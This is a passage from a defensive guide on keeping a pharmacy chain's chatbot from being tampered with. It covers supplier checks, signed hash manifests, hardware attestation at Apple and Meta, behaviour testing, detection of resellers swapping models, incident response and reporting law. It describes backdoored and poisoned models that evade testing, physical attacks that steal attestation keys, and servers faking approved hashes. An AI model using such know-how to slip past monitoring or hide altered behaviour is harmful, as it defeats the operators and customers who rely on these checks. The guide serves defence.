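The pharmacy chain can't hash the model's weights or trace its training data because it has neither, and Microsoft's scanner doesn't work on a model that customers can reach only over the internet. When the chain asks its supplier about staff access, it should also ask about the model.

| Question for the supplier | A useful answer | A weak answer |
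|---|---|---|
| When do your servers check the signature on the weights? | At every load, and they refuse a model that fails | "We encrypt our models", which protects secrecy, not integrity |
| Who can change late-stage training data and filters? | A stated number of people, and software requires a second approval | "Only trusted staff" |
| Can you trace the data behind the version we use? | Yes, including data from contractors and from other models | "We use reputable sources" |
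| How do you look for backdoors? | Named tests on the weights, with results on models that the supplier poisoned on purpose | "We test thoroughly before release" |
| What will you tell us, and when? | Notice before a new version, and prompt warning of any suspected tampering | "We are always improving the service" |

The chain can't verify most of the supplier's answers, but a supplier that has thought about the subject will at least have some. The chain should get the important answers into the contract.

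A company that gets its model from a supplier should also ask for a fixed version, so that the model doesn't change without notice, and test each new version with the same 2,000 questions before customers use it. These tests can catch sabotage, bias and ordinary mistakes, but probably not a backdoor. Outside tests can sometimes show that a supplier has substituted a different model, but they can't show that the right model hasn't been tampered with.

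Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying from several developers and having their models check each other's work. The pharmacy could send every answer about a medicine to a second company's model and refer the customer to a pharmacist if the two disagree. If a fifth of its conversations concern medicines, that means 20,000 checks a day, and a 1% disagreement rate would send 200 customers a day to a pharmacist. The second model must be independent of the first, which is hard to arrange because two chatbots with different names may run on the same underlying model, and models from different companies may have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

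For the most dangerous questions, such as those about doses, the chain can use ordinary code to display the approved leaflet's text word for word instead of letting the model write the answer. A poisoned model can't change that text, but the answers will be stiffer, and the code will sometimes fail to recognise a question about doses.

The chain could instead download an open model, one whose weights anyone can copy, and run it on its own servers. That would let it check the publisher's signature, scan the files for malware and run a backdoor scanner. But it would also have to guard the weights itself, and if it fine-tuned the model on its own examples, any employee who could edit those examples could poison the model. For a pharmacy chain with no machine-learning staff, the extra checks probably don't justify the extra work and risk.

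## Checking what is running and restoring the approved version

Approval rules, signatures and pinned packages apply before a chatbot answers a customer. Someone may still get past them, so the pharmacy chain also needs to check the running chatbot. It can compare hashes, use hardware that reports what a server has loaded, or ask the chatbot questions and examine its answers.

### Comparing hashes in service

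Each approved release should come with a manifest, a signed list of hashes for the server code, system prompt, settings and leaflets. A small checking program computes the same hashes from the live system and compares them with the list. It should run under a separate account that people who edit or release the chatbot cannot access.

A server that verifies signatures at loading will refuse a prompt that someone altered in storage. Repeated checks are for changes made after loading, and running them more often reduces the number of conversations an altered version handles. The chain handles about 69 conversations a minute. If a change comes at a random moment, a daily check leaves the altered version in use for 12 hours on average, or about 50,000 conversations. An hourly check reduces that to about 2,100, and a check every five minutes to about 170.

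An intruder could still change the prompt for two minutes and then put it back. To catch this, the chain can place a relay, a small separate program, between its server and the AI company. For every request, the relay should hash the fixed text of the system prompt and store the hash with the time and the conversation number. It should record separately the parts that change legitimately, such as today's date. Otherwise every request will produce a mismatch and staff will soon ignore the alarm.

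For a rented model, the chain can only record the name and version that the supplier reports with each answer.

Matching hashes don't guarantee normal answers either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's responses worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to one model. Nobody had tampered with the model, so comparing its weights with the approved copy would probably have shown no difference.

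A more serious weakness is that an intruder who controls a server can make it report the approved hashes while it runs something else. Outsiders have the same problem with the company, which could also report one version and run another. They can check code that runs on their own devices. The tool Code Verify, for example, compares the code that WhatsApp's website sends to a browser with a hash held by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company independent of WhatsApp's owner, Meta. But a chatbot's prompt and model stay on the server, where a browser can't read them.

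### How attestation works at Apple and Meta

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine has loaded. The hardware hashes the software as the machine starts and signs the result with a key that the software can't extract. *Private Cloud Compute* describes such a system, which Apple announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone.

Apple records the hashes of each release in a public log that allows only additions, so it can't remove an entry. When a server starts, it runs only code that Apple has signed, and the same protection covers the model's files. Before sending a request, an iPhone receives a short list of available servers. It checks each server's certificate and compares the hashes in the server's attestation with those in the log. Then it encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. One of them decrypts the request,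 runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. If an intruder had loaded altered software on a server, the software's hashes would not be in the log, and the phone would not encrypt the request for that server.

Meta's Private Processing, which WhatsApp uses to summarise messages, follows a similar sequence. *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (Meta, 2025) describes how the phone opens an encrypted session with a protected virtual machine and checks the machine's hashes against a record kept by a third party. The phone sends the messages only after this check, and encrypts them with a temporary key that Meta can't access.

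The third party is again Cloudflare. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), an audit that Meta commissioned, Cloudflare's log also holds hashes of the prompts that the model receives. A chatbot operator should do the same, because a log that covers only software would not reveal an edit to the chatbot's instructions.

Both systems rely on an app for the check. The pharmacy's customers use ordinary browsers, and Apple notes that browsers have no widely deployed way to confirm what software a cloud service is running. If the AI company offered attestation, the pharmacy's server could check it for the customers, but the customers would then have to trust that server.

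### What attestation can miss

Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that it is harmless. If Apple or Meta approved a poisoned model and put its hash in the log, every phone would accept it. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that a hash means little until someone ties it to an audit or to public code. A log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, but it stops an operator from deploying a malicious version and later hiding that it did so. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a log entry, so a phone may use a release for weeks before outside researchers can examine it.

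The hashes also have to cover everything that affects the machine's behaviour. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), another security audit, found that an attacker could compromise the protected machines through environment variables, settings passed to a program when it starts. It also found that outsiders couldn't rebuild the machine's software to confirm its hash. Trail of Bits rated both problems high severity.

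A less severe finding was that log entries never expired, so a phone might accept an old release with a known flaw. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* (2025), last updated in October 2026, has a section on expiring and revoking releases. The audit therefore shows what can go wrong with attestation, but it may not describe Meta's current system.

An attacker with physical access to a server can also defeat the hardware's protections. In 2025 researchers published three such attacks: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The first two worked only on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also worked on the type used with the latest protected machines from Intel and AMD. The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker could run altered software and still present valid attestations. The researchers also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI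 chips, which depends on the same protected machines. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks.

The company that owns the building therefore has to keep attackers away from the machines, although attestation is supposed to reduce the need to trust that company. Apple did plan for physical attacks. It photographs the components of each server before sealing it, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival. Its phones reject any server without a certificate from this process. Trail of Bits found that Meta's attestation was not tied to Meta's own machines, so an attacker might pass the check with a key taken from any genuine AMD server, including one they had bought.

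Apple's system now also runs on Google Cloud, using Intel and Nvidia technology of the kind attacked in 2025. No one has reported an attack on those servers, and an attacker would first have to get into the data centre. Attestation remains a serious obstacle for a remote intruder or an employee with only a password.

### What Grok's published prompts prove

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub after the unauthorised edit of May 2025. It also promised to keep them up to date, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records. Publication proves that xAI posted a certain text on a certain date. It doesn't prove that Grok was using that text, because nothing ties the file on GitHub to the servers.

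The difference became visible two months later, when xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts partly on an instruction not to be afraid to offend people. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to update the repository automatically with each release.

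Asking the chatbot for its prompt is also unreliable. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the model, reported that it would not show its prompt, though Willison later added that this might have been a display fault. When another user obtained a prompt from it, Willison warned that the model might have searched for the ordinary version's prompt and repeated that.

Published prompts still help people hold a company accountable for its stated instructions to a chatbot. In July 2025, Willison (2025) could quote the exact sentences telling Grok not to trust web sources about its own identity, because xAI had published them. If a customer had later shown that Grok was behaving otherwise, they could have asked xAI to explain the difference.

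But xAI has not kept the repository current. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the prompts were last changed on 18 November 2025, while six of the company's eight other repositories had changed in August or September. The page for xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* lists several newer products, including Grok 4.6, released on 12 August 2026. It is hard to believe that the prompts stayed the same through all those releases.

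xAI has not stopped publishing altogether. In July 2026 it released the code of its coding tool, Grok Build, after users complained that the tool was uploading their files, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. By April 2026, though, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products.

xAI could turn its repository into much better evidence by doing what Meta does, which is to put a hash of each prompt in a log that another company keeps and let users' apps check it.

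### How many questions a test needs

A behaviour test checks the chatbot's answers, so it can detect a change whatever the cause. The pharmacy asks the approved version a fixed set of questions, saves the answers, and then asks the running chatbot the same questions every night. A model rarely words an answer the same way twice, so the pharmacy should compare particular facts, such as the maximum dose of ibuprofen.

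Suppose tampering affects 1% of answers. Each question then has a 99% chance of getting an unaltered answer, and the chance that n independent questions all do is 0.99ⁿ. With 299 questions, that chance is just below 5%, so the chain has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered answer. If tampering affects only 0.1% of answers, the chain needs 2,995 questions for the same chance.

The questions have to be independent. Asking about ibuprofen in 299 different ways is closer to asking one question than 299. The chain also has to recognise bad answers. If its marking program spots only half of them, the chain needs to ask 598 questions.

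Tampering is also harder to detect when the approved version makes mistakes of its own. If that version already gets 1% of answers wrong, one bad answer doesn't prove tampering, and the chain has to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. A test needs about 1,700 questions to have a 95% chance of detecting that rise, if the chain accepts a false alarm in one test out of 20. With nightly tests, staff would investigate a false alarm about every three weeks.

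None of this helps against a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows, because the chain's questions will almost certainly not contain it.

### Whether an API serves the model it claims

Customers reach a rented model through an API, an address to which their programs send requests. They see only the text that comes back, so a dishonest provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model for the one they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models, whose services had been used in 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models at each of three resellers with a fingerprint test, which compares answers to selected questions with the typical answers of known models.

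Of the 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed. At two resellers, for instance, answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the test reported a substitution 3% of the time when there was none and missed 5% of actual substitutions. False alarms would therefore explain only about one of the 11 failures. Zhang and colleagues still treat a match as evidence of a model's identity rather than proof.

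Their results for medical questions are the most worrying for a pharmacy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through the official API, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. The fingerprint test still identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed this dangerous drop in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't establish what caused the drop.

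Quality tests can miss a substitution too. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers tested the real Qwen model, it scored 43% on hard science questions, against 45% for the real GPT-4o-mini. The difference was clear only on a mathematics competition, where Qwen scored 3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14%.

A provider may also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) tested a method that counts answers the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. Substitution is hard to detect because honest providers also alter a model's style, for example by changing its randomness or adding a default system prompt. Once the researchers had allowed for such settings, two earlier methods could not detect a provider that replaced 10% of answers in tests using 200 requests.

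With the same number of requests, *API-TAIL* caught the replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. It raised false alarms on at most 7% of tests of any ordinary honest endpoint. But it did poorly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform. When the provider replaced 10% of answers, it caught this substitute 42% of the time in short answers with fixed settings, and never in longer answers with the provider's default settings. When the provider replaced a quarter of those longer answers, it caught the substitute only 7% of the time. The method also needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, so it can't audit a closed model.

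For closed models, a customer can compare the suspect API with the official one. *KBF* (2026) uses questions that the official model answers consistently, preferring those that a cheaper model answers differently. In its test, the method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 controls without substitutions. It suits a company that buys through a reseller, but it can't detect tampering with the official model, because both sides of the comparison would be affected.

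Change detection avoids that problem by comparing an API's current output with its earlier output. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words and found 37 suspected changes. They report that two providers did not answer their inquiries and two others declined to give details.

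Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace disclosed these probabilities. A later method from some of the same researchers needs only the model's text output. It looks for inputs where the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. A tiny change in the weights then makes one word much more likely than the other. Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One provider's public record of changes confirmed that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents a year per endpoint.

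These tests may detect a new backdoor without using its trigger, since further training usually shifts weights throughout a model. Neither study tested this, and the 2025 study found that training through a small adapter was much harder to detect. A model poisoned before the first measurement will look unchanged. An alarm doesn't show what has changed, and many alarms will come from legitimate updates. A pharmacy that pays for a fixed version has good reason to ring the supplier and rerun the medical questions after any alarm.

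### What to do when a check fails

Suppose the pharmacy hasn't yet set up frequent checks. At 2 a.m. a customer complains that the chatbot recommended twice the maximum dose of a painkiller, and the person on call finds a strange sentence in the system prompt.

They should begin by saving the altered prompt and the logs to an account that the intruder can't reach. This takes seconds if engineers have prepared a command for it. The command should also hash each copy and record who made it and when, so that the chain can later show that nobody has altered the evidence. The tamper-proof logs that Banerjee and Aarne recommend are useful here, because an intruder will want to delete the ordinary ones.

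The person on call then stops the chatbot by sending customers to a page with a telephone number. The server should stay on but disconnected from other systems, because a restart would erase its memory, which may contain the intruder's program. Copying the memory and disk might take half an hour, so a dangerous chatbot should be closed to customers first. If the fault is less dangerous, the chain could instead limit the chatbot's answers to opening hours and approved leaflets.

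The chain should next restore a release known to be good, which may not be the last one before the strange sentence appeared. If the logs show that the intruder first got in three weeks ago, last week's server software may contain a backdoor. The chain should take a release from before the intrusion, build it on new servers and compare it with its manifest. Staff then review each change made since that release and reapply the legitimate ones. Otherwise, the restored prompt will lack the warning about the recalled cough syrup.

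Before customers return, the chain replaces every password, token and key that the old servers could use, and ends all open sessions. It should do so even without proof that any were stolen, as OpenAI did with its signing certificates. The new credentials should go only to the new servers, since an intruder still on an old server could copy them.

Staff also have to find out what users were told. The altered prompt went live at 8 p.m., six hours before the complaint, and about 25,000 conversations took place in that time. If a fifth concerned medicines, staff have 5,000 to examine. They can start with those that mention the painkiller. They can contact customers who were logged in, but will need to post a notice on the website for everyone else. They may want to remove bad answers from public view, as somebody did with many of Grok's replies in May 2025, but should keep a copy of each.

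Strong privacy protections make this step harder. Apple's servers delete each request after answering it and keep no general-purpose log, so the company could not read back what its users were told. A chatbot operator that wants similar privacy can at least store the time and the prompt's hash for each conversation, to count how many people used the altered version.

Finally, the chain retests the restored chatbot, including with the attack that let the intruder in. If 299 new and varied questions produce no bad answers, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers are bad. It can then reopen the chatbot to a small share of customers before letting everyone back.

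### When restoration comes before evidence

Restoring last night's backup can destroy evidence, even though it would have the chatbot giving safe answers again within minutes. If the chain keeps its prompts and chat logs in one database, restoring the backup overwrites every conversation since it was made. If restarting the server also erases its memory and local logs, the investigators have very little left to examine.

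| What the chain needs to know | If it saved the evidence first | If it restored the backup first |
|---|---|---|
| What the altered prompt told the model | The exact text | A guess from customers' screenshots |
| When the change took effect | 8 p.m., from the database's log | Some time since the last confirmed check, two weeks ago |
| Which account made it | The account named in the log | Unknown, so every editor is under suspicion |
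| Which conversations to examine | 5,000 about medicines | Up to 280,000 about medicines, with the most recent missing |
| How the intruder got in | Engineers can trace the route and close it | Unknown, and the same route may still be open |

The intruder could then repeat the change the next night. The chain would also struggle to show its insurer, or a customer who took the wrong dose, what had happened.

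Staff under pressure may forget a written instruction to save the evidence, so the software should save it automatically. The emergency control that lets one person restore the approved prompt should copy the current prompt and logs before it changes anything. If the copy fails, the control should still take the chatbot offline, but leave the old server and its database untouched until an engineer arrives.

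## Security measures and incident reports that the law requires

The evidence that the pharmacy chain saves before restoring its chatbot will also help it report the incident to regulators, which it may have to do within a day. The EU, the UK and the United States have no general law on tampering with chatbots. The duties to prevent and report tampering come from laws on personal data, AI, software products and essential services, and each law covers only some chatbots.

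| Rule | Chatbots it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Any that handle personal data, which is nearly all | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The most powerful general-purpose models | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Installed apps, but generally not chatbots used only in a browser | Reporting in force; the rest starts on 11 December 2027 |
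| EU NIS2 Directive | Those of larger organisations in listed sectors, including health | In force through national laws |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Those of most businesses | In force |
| California's SB 53 | The most powerful models, at their developers | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The most powerful models, at their developers | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| UK AI security code | Any | Voluntary |

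### Personal data and Article 32 of the GDPR

Customers tell a pharmacy chain's chatbot their names, symptoms and order numbers, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers the chatbot whatever model it runs on. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk, given the state of the art, the cost, and how likely and serious the harm would be. Its examples include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and on processors, which handle the data on its behalf. The pharmacy chain is the controller, and the AI company and the supplier of the chat widget are normally processors.

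Article 32 also covers insiders. People who work for a controller or processor may generally use personal data only on the controller's instructions, and the controller and processor must both take steps to ensure this. An editor who makes the chatbot reveal other people's orders breaks that rule. The article also covers outside attacks, such as the one on Ticketmaster's chat widget, over which the UK regulator fined the company.

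Article 32 of the GDPR lets the company choose its own security measures and doesn't mention two-person approval, signed prompts or a limit on the number of editors. In a 2023 case against Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. A chain that lets 40 people edit the live prompt without keeping a log would have difficulty proving that.

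The article protects personal data, not the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. It covers the system prompt only as far as the prompt affects how customers' data is handled. A line about identity checks clearly does, but a line about the maximum dose of ibuprofen probably doesn't. The UK GDPR, the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, has almost the same wording.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

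*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that only high-risk AI systems have to meet the security requirements of Article 15. High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A chatbot that gives opening hours and quotes leaflets is probably not high-risk. The pharmacy's chatbot could become high-risk if the chain offered it to calculate individual patients' doses, which might make it a medical device, or to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

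These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity. This includes, where appropriate, defences against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. The Act also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance.

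Nolte and colleagues say the article treats deliberate attacks by third parties as a matter of cybersecurity and accidental faults as a matter of robustness. A deliberate edit by the company's own employee fits neither category well, because an employee is not obviously a third party. A regulator could still rely on the general requirement of appropriate cybersecurity. Whether the employee counts as a third party may depend on which company is the provider, the one legally responsible for the system. If the supplier is the provider, the pharmacy chain's employee is arguably a third party. That argument is much weaker if the chain has put its own name on a high-risk system, because the chain then becomes the provider.

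Other articles are more useful against insiders. Article 17 requires providers to have written procedures for managing modifications and to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Article 12 requires automatic logs that help to identify substantial modifications, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A provider with 40 editors and no change procedure would be in breach even if nobody tampered with the system. But these articles also cover only high-risk systems, so they would not apply to an ordinary chatbot such as Grok.

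Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late. The European Commission had asked for them by 30 April 2025, according to Nolte and colleagues. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists the one on AI cybersecurity as a draft. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that builds a high-risk system on a rented model is responsible for complying, although it may lack the technical information to show that it does. The Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to provide what is needed.

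### The largest models under the AI Act

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The strictest of these duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers of these models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

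The Act doesn't define "adequate". Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists threats such as leaks, unauthorised releases, ways around safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing the weights and data sets, but doesn't specifically mention altered weights. Banerjee and Aarne found the same emphasis on secrecy over integrity in work on protecting models.

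Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is more explicit about insiders. According to Delaney and colleagues, signatories must protect against insider threats, including sabotage by the models themselves, and describe all their security measures to the AI Office. The code also asks them to run background checks on staff who can read or change unreleased weights, and to check training data for signs of tampering. Signatories have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity.

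xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter in July 2025, about ten weeks after the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt. The chapter's security measures concentrate on model weights, so a company could follow them closely and still have a poorly protected system prompt.

### Installed apps under the Cyber Resilience Act

According to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, the Act covers software and hardware products and any remote data processing they depend on. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 clarified which chatbots that includes. An app installed on a customer's phone is covered, but a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of a covered product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The guidance isn't binding, but cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Act, expects national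 authorities to use it as their reference point.

The Act therefore probably doesn't cover the pharmacy's website chatbot, but it does cover the same chatbot in the chain's phone app. If the chain sells or gives away the app under its own name, it is the manufacturer, even if it bought most of the parts. The app's server code counts as part of the product if the chain designed the code or had someone design it, and the app needs it to perform one of its functions. It is less clear whether the rented model counts, because the AI company developed it for many customers and not under the chain's responsibility.

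NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says the duty also covers apps already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. Manufacturers must report a flaw in a third-party package only if attackers have exploited it in their own product, but they must normally tell the package's maintainer either way.

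The two infected packages reached OpenAI in 2026, before this duty began. The ChatGPT desktop app is installed software, so if malware got into its signing workflow today, OpenAI would have 24 hours to decide whether to report it.

When the Act's security requirements start on 11 December 2027, products will have to protect data, commands, programs and configuration against unauthorised modification, as far as the risk requires. This is probably the clearest integrity requirement in any of these laws, and it doesn't distinguish between insiders and outsiders. But it refers to changes that the user has not authorised, which suits the settings on a customer's phone better than a prompt on the chain's server. Apps put on the market before that date will have to meet the requirements only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards.

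### Reasonable security and frontier developers in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on data security. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, uses its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the benefits of the practice don't outweigh that injury. In security cases, the FTC asks whether a company's precautions were reasonable, given the company's size, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better security.

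Companies learn what security counts as reasonable largely from the FTC's cases against others. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera business, of giving employees and contractors unnecessary access to customers' private videos, and said one employee had viewed thousands of them. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. The pharmacy chain would have a similar weakness if all 40 editors could change a live prompt when only eight needed to, although nobody had altered a product in Ring's case. The FTC has had difficulty turning its standard into orders. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded reasonable security without saying what the company had to do.

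Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. These developers must publish a plan that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or theft by people inside or outside the company. The statute explicitly mentions both insiders and modification, which Article 15 of the AI Act does not. New York's RAISE Act has substantially identical text, according to Delaney and colleagues.

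Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The developer must still follow what it has published, so a developer with a modest plan may find it easier to comply than one that promises more. Developers must also report every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, on risks from their internal use of models.

Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Under SB 53, unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers altered weights before anyone is hurt may therefore not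 have to report them, even though a warning would help its customers most at that point.

Neither state's law applies to the pharmacy chain, even if it rents a model that is covered.

### The UK's voluntary code

The most specific official guidance on system prompts is voluntary. The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, asks developers to keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how a system works. It also asks developers who share parts of a model to publish hashes of those parts, and organisations that run AI systems to monitor their logs for unexpected behaviour.

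Regulators cannot fine a company just for ignoring the code, but a pharmacy chain that followed it could cite this as evidence of appropriate security under the UK GDPR. A chain that didn't know about the code might face difficult questions about its security after a breach.

### An altered prompt that discloses customers' data

Suppose the pharmacy chain operates in an EU country and offers its chatbot through its website and a phone app. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026, one of its editors deletes the instruction to check a customer's identity before discussing an order. At 2 p.m. a customer complains that the chatbot has described someone else's prescription. By 4 p.m. staff have confirmed from the logs that this happened to 600 people.

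The GDPR gives the chain 72 hours to report the breach after becoming aware of it. European data protection authorities take "aware" to mean reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The 72 hours therefore start at about 4 p.m., provided that staff investigated the complaint promptly. It would make little sense to count from 9 a.m., when the editor knew, because the editor was the culprit. US health privacy rules specifically exclude the culprit's knowledge.

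The NIS2 Directive, the EU's security law for important sectors, probably applies too. It covers larger healthcare providers, and the EU's definition of healthcare includes dispensing medicines. An incident is significant under NIS2 if it can seriously disrupt the organisation's services, cause it serious financial loss, or cause considerable damage to other people. The disclosure of 600 people's prescriptions could well count as significant.

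| Who must report | To whom | By when | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain, under the GDPR | The data protection authority | 4 p.m. on Thursday 10 December | Awareness of the personal data breach |
| The chain, under the GDPR | The 600 people affected | Without undue delay | A finding that the breach is likely to put them at high risk |
| A processor, if it discovers the breach | The chain | Without undue delay | The processor's own awareness |
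| The chain, under NIS2 | The national cybersecurity authority or incident response team | Early warning by 4 p.m. on Tuesday; notification by 4 p.m. on Thursday; final report a month after that | Awareness of the significant incident |
| The chain, under the Cyber Resilience Act, because of its app | The national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning by 4 p.m. on Tuesday; notification by 4 p.m. on Thursday; final report a month after that | Awareness of the severe incident |

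The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the later NIS2 deadlines, and cyberresilienceact.eu gives the matching one-month limit for a final report under the Cyber Resilience Act. The table above assumes that the chain recognises how serious the incident is by 4 p.m. on Monday. If it doesn't realise until Tuesday that the app is affected, the period for that report may start later.

The chain should expect to have to tell the 600 people about the disclosure, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German pharmacy Lindenapotheke, that details of customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even when the medicines need no prescription.

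Three reports about one incident can easily contradict each other, particularly if different departments write them, so Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to align their reporting procedures. The first reports can be incomplete, so the chain should send what it knows on time and add the rest later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches. The chain would then have until Friday to file its GDPR report, but its early warnings would still be due on Tuesday.

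In the UK, the chain would have the same 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner, and would also have to tell the customers. In the United States, pharmacies usually have to follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Under HIPAA, the chain would have to notify the customers and the Department of Health and Human Services without unreasonable delay, and no later than 5 February 2027, 60 days after discovery. State laws may set shorter limits. The FTC's general standard of reasonable security does not add a reporting duty, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply to the chain.

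### False answers without a data leak

Now suppose that the editor doesn't change the identity check but doubles the maximum dose that the chatbot states for a painkiller. The chatbot tells 600 people the wrong dose before anyone notices, but it discloses no data.

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Changing a dose in the system prompt is not such a breach, because the prompt contains rules for the chatbot, not personal data. The GDPR therefore does not require the chain to report the change to the data protection authority or notify customers, nor does it require the processor to inform the chain. The same is true under the UK GDPR, and HIPAA likewise requires notification only after a breach of health information.

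The chain needs evidence before it relies on this. The editor might also have read chat logs or changed customers' records, and then the GDPR's duties could apply after all. If the chain has restored an old backup over its logs, it may be unable to rule that out.

The main remaining duty comes from NIS2, whose definition of an incident includes events that compromise the integrity of data or services (Springlex, 2024). For certain digital businesses, such as online marketplaces, EU rules also reproduced on Springlex treat an incident as significant if it could cause death or considerable damage to someone's health. That rule doesn't apply directly to a pharmacy, but 600 dangerous answers about a medicine could easily meet the general test of considerable damage to other people. The chain should therefore still send its early warning by Tuesday afternoon and, where appropriate, tell the customers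 who use the service.

The Cyber Resilience Act may also require a report about the phone app. An incident can count as severe if it affects a product's ability to protect the integrity of important data or functions, even if no data leaks. Advice about medicines is arguably an important function of a pharmacy's app, but nobody has tested this yet. If the chain is unsure, it can report voluntarily.

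The AI Act doesn't yet require incident reports for the chatbot. Even if it were high-risk, the rules that classify it as such don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. After that, the provider of a high-risk chatbot would have to report a "serious incident", which includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, as defined in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadline at 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, or ten days if someone has died. The duty depends on harm to people, so 600 wrong answers that everyone ignored would probably not require a report.

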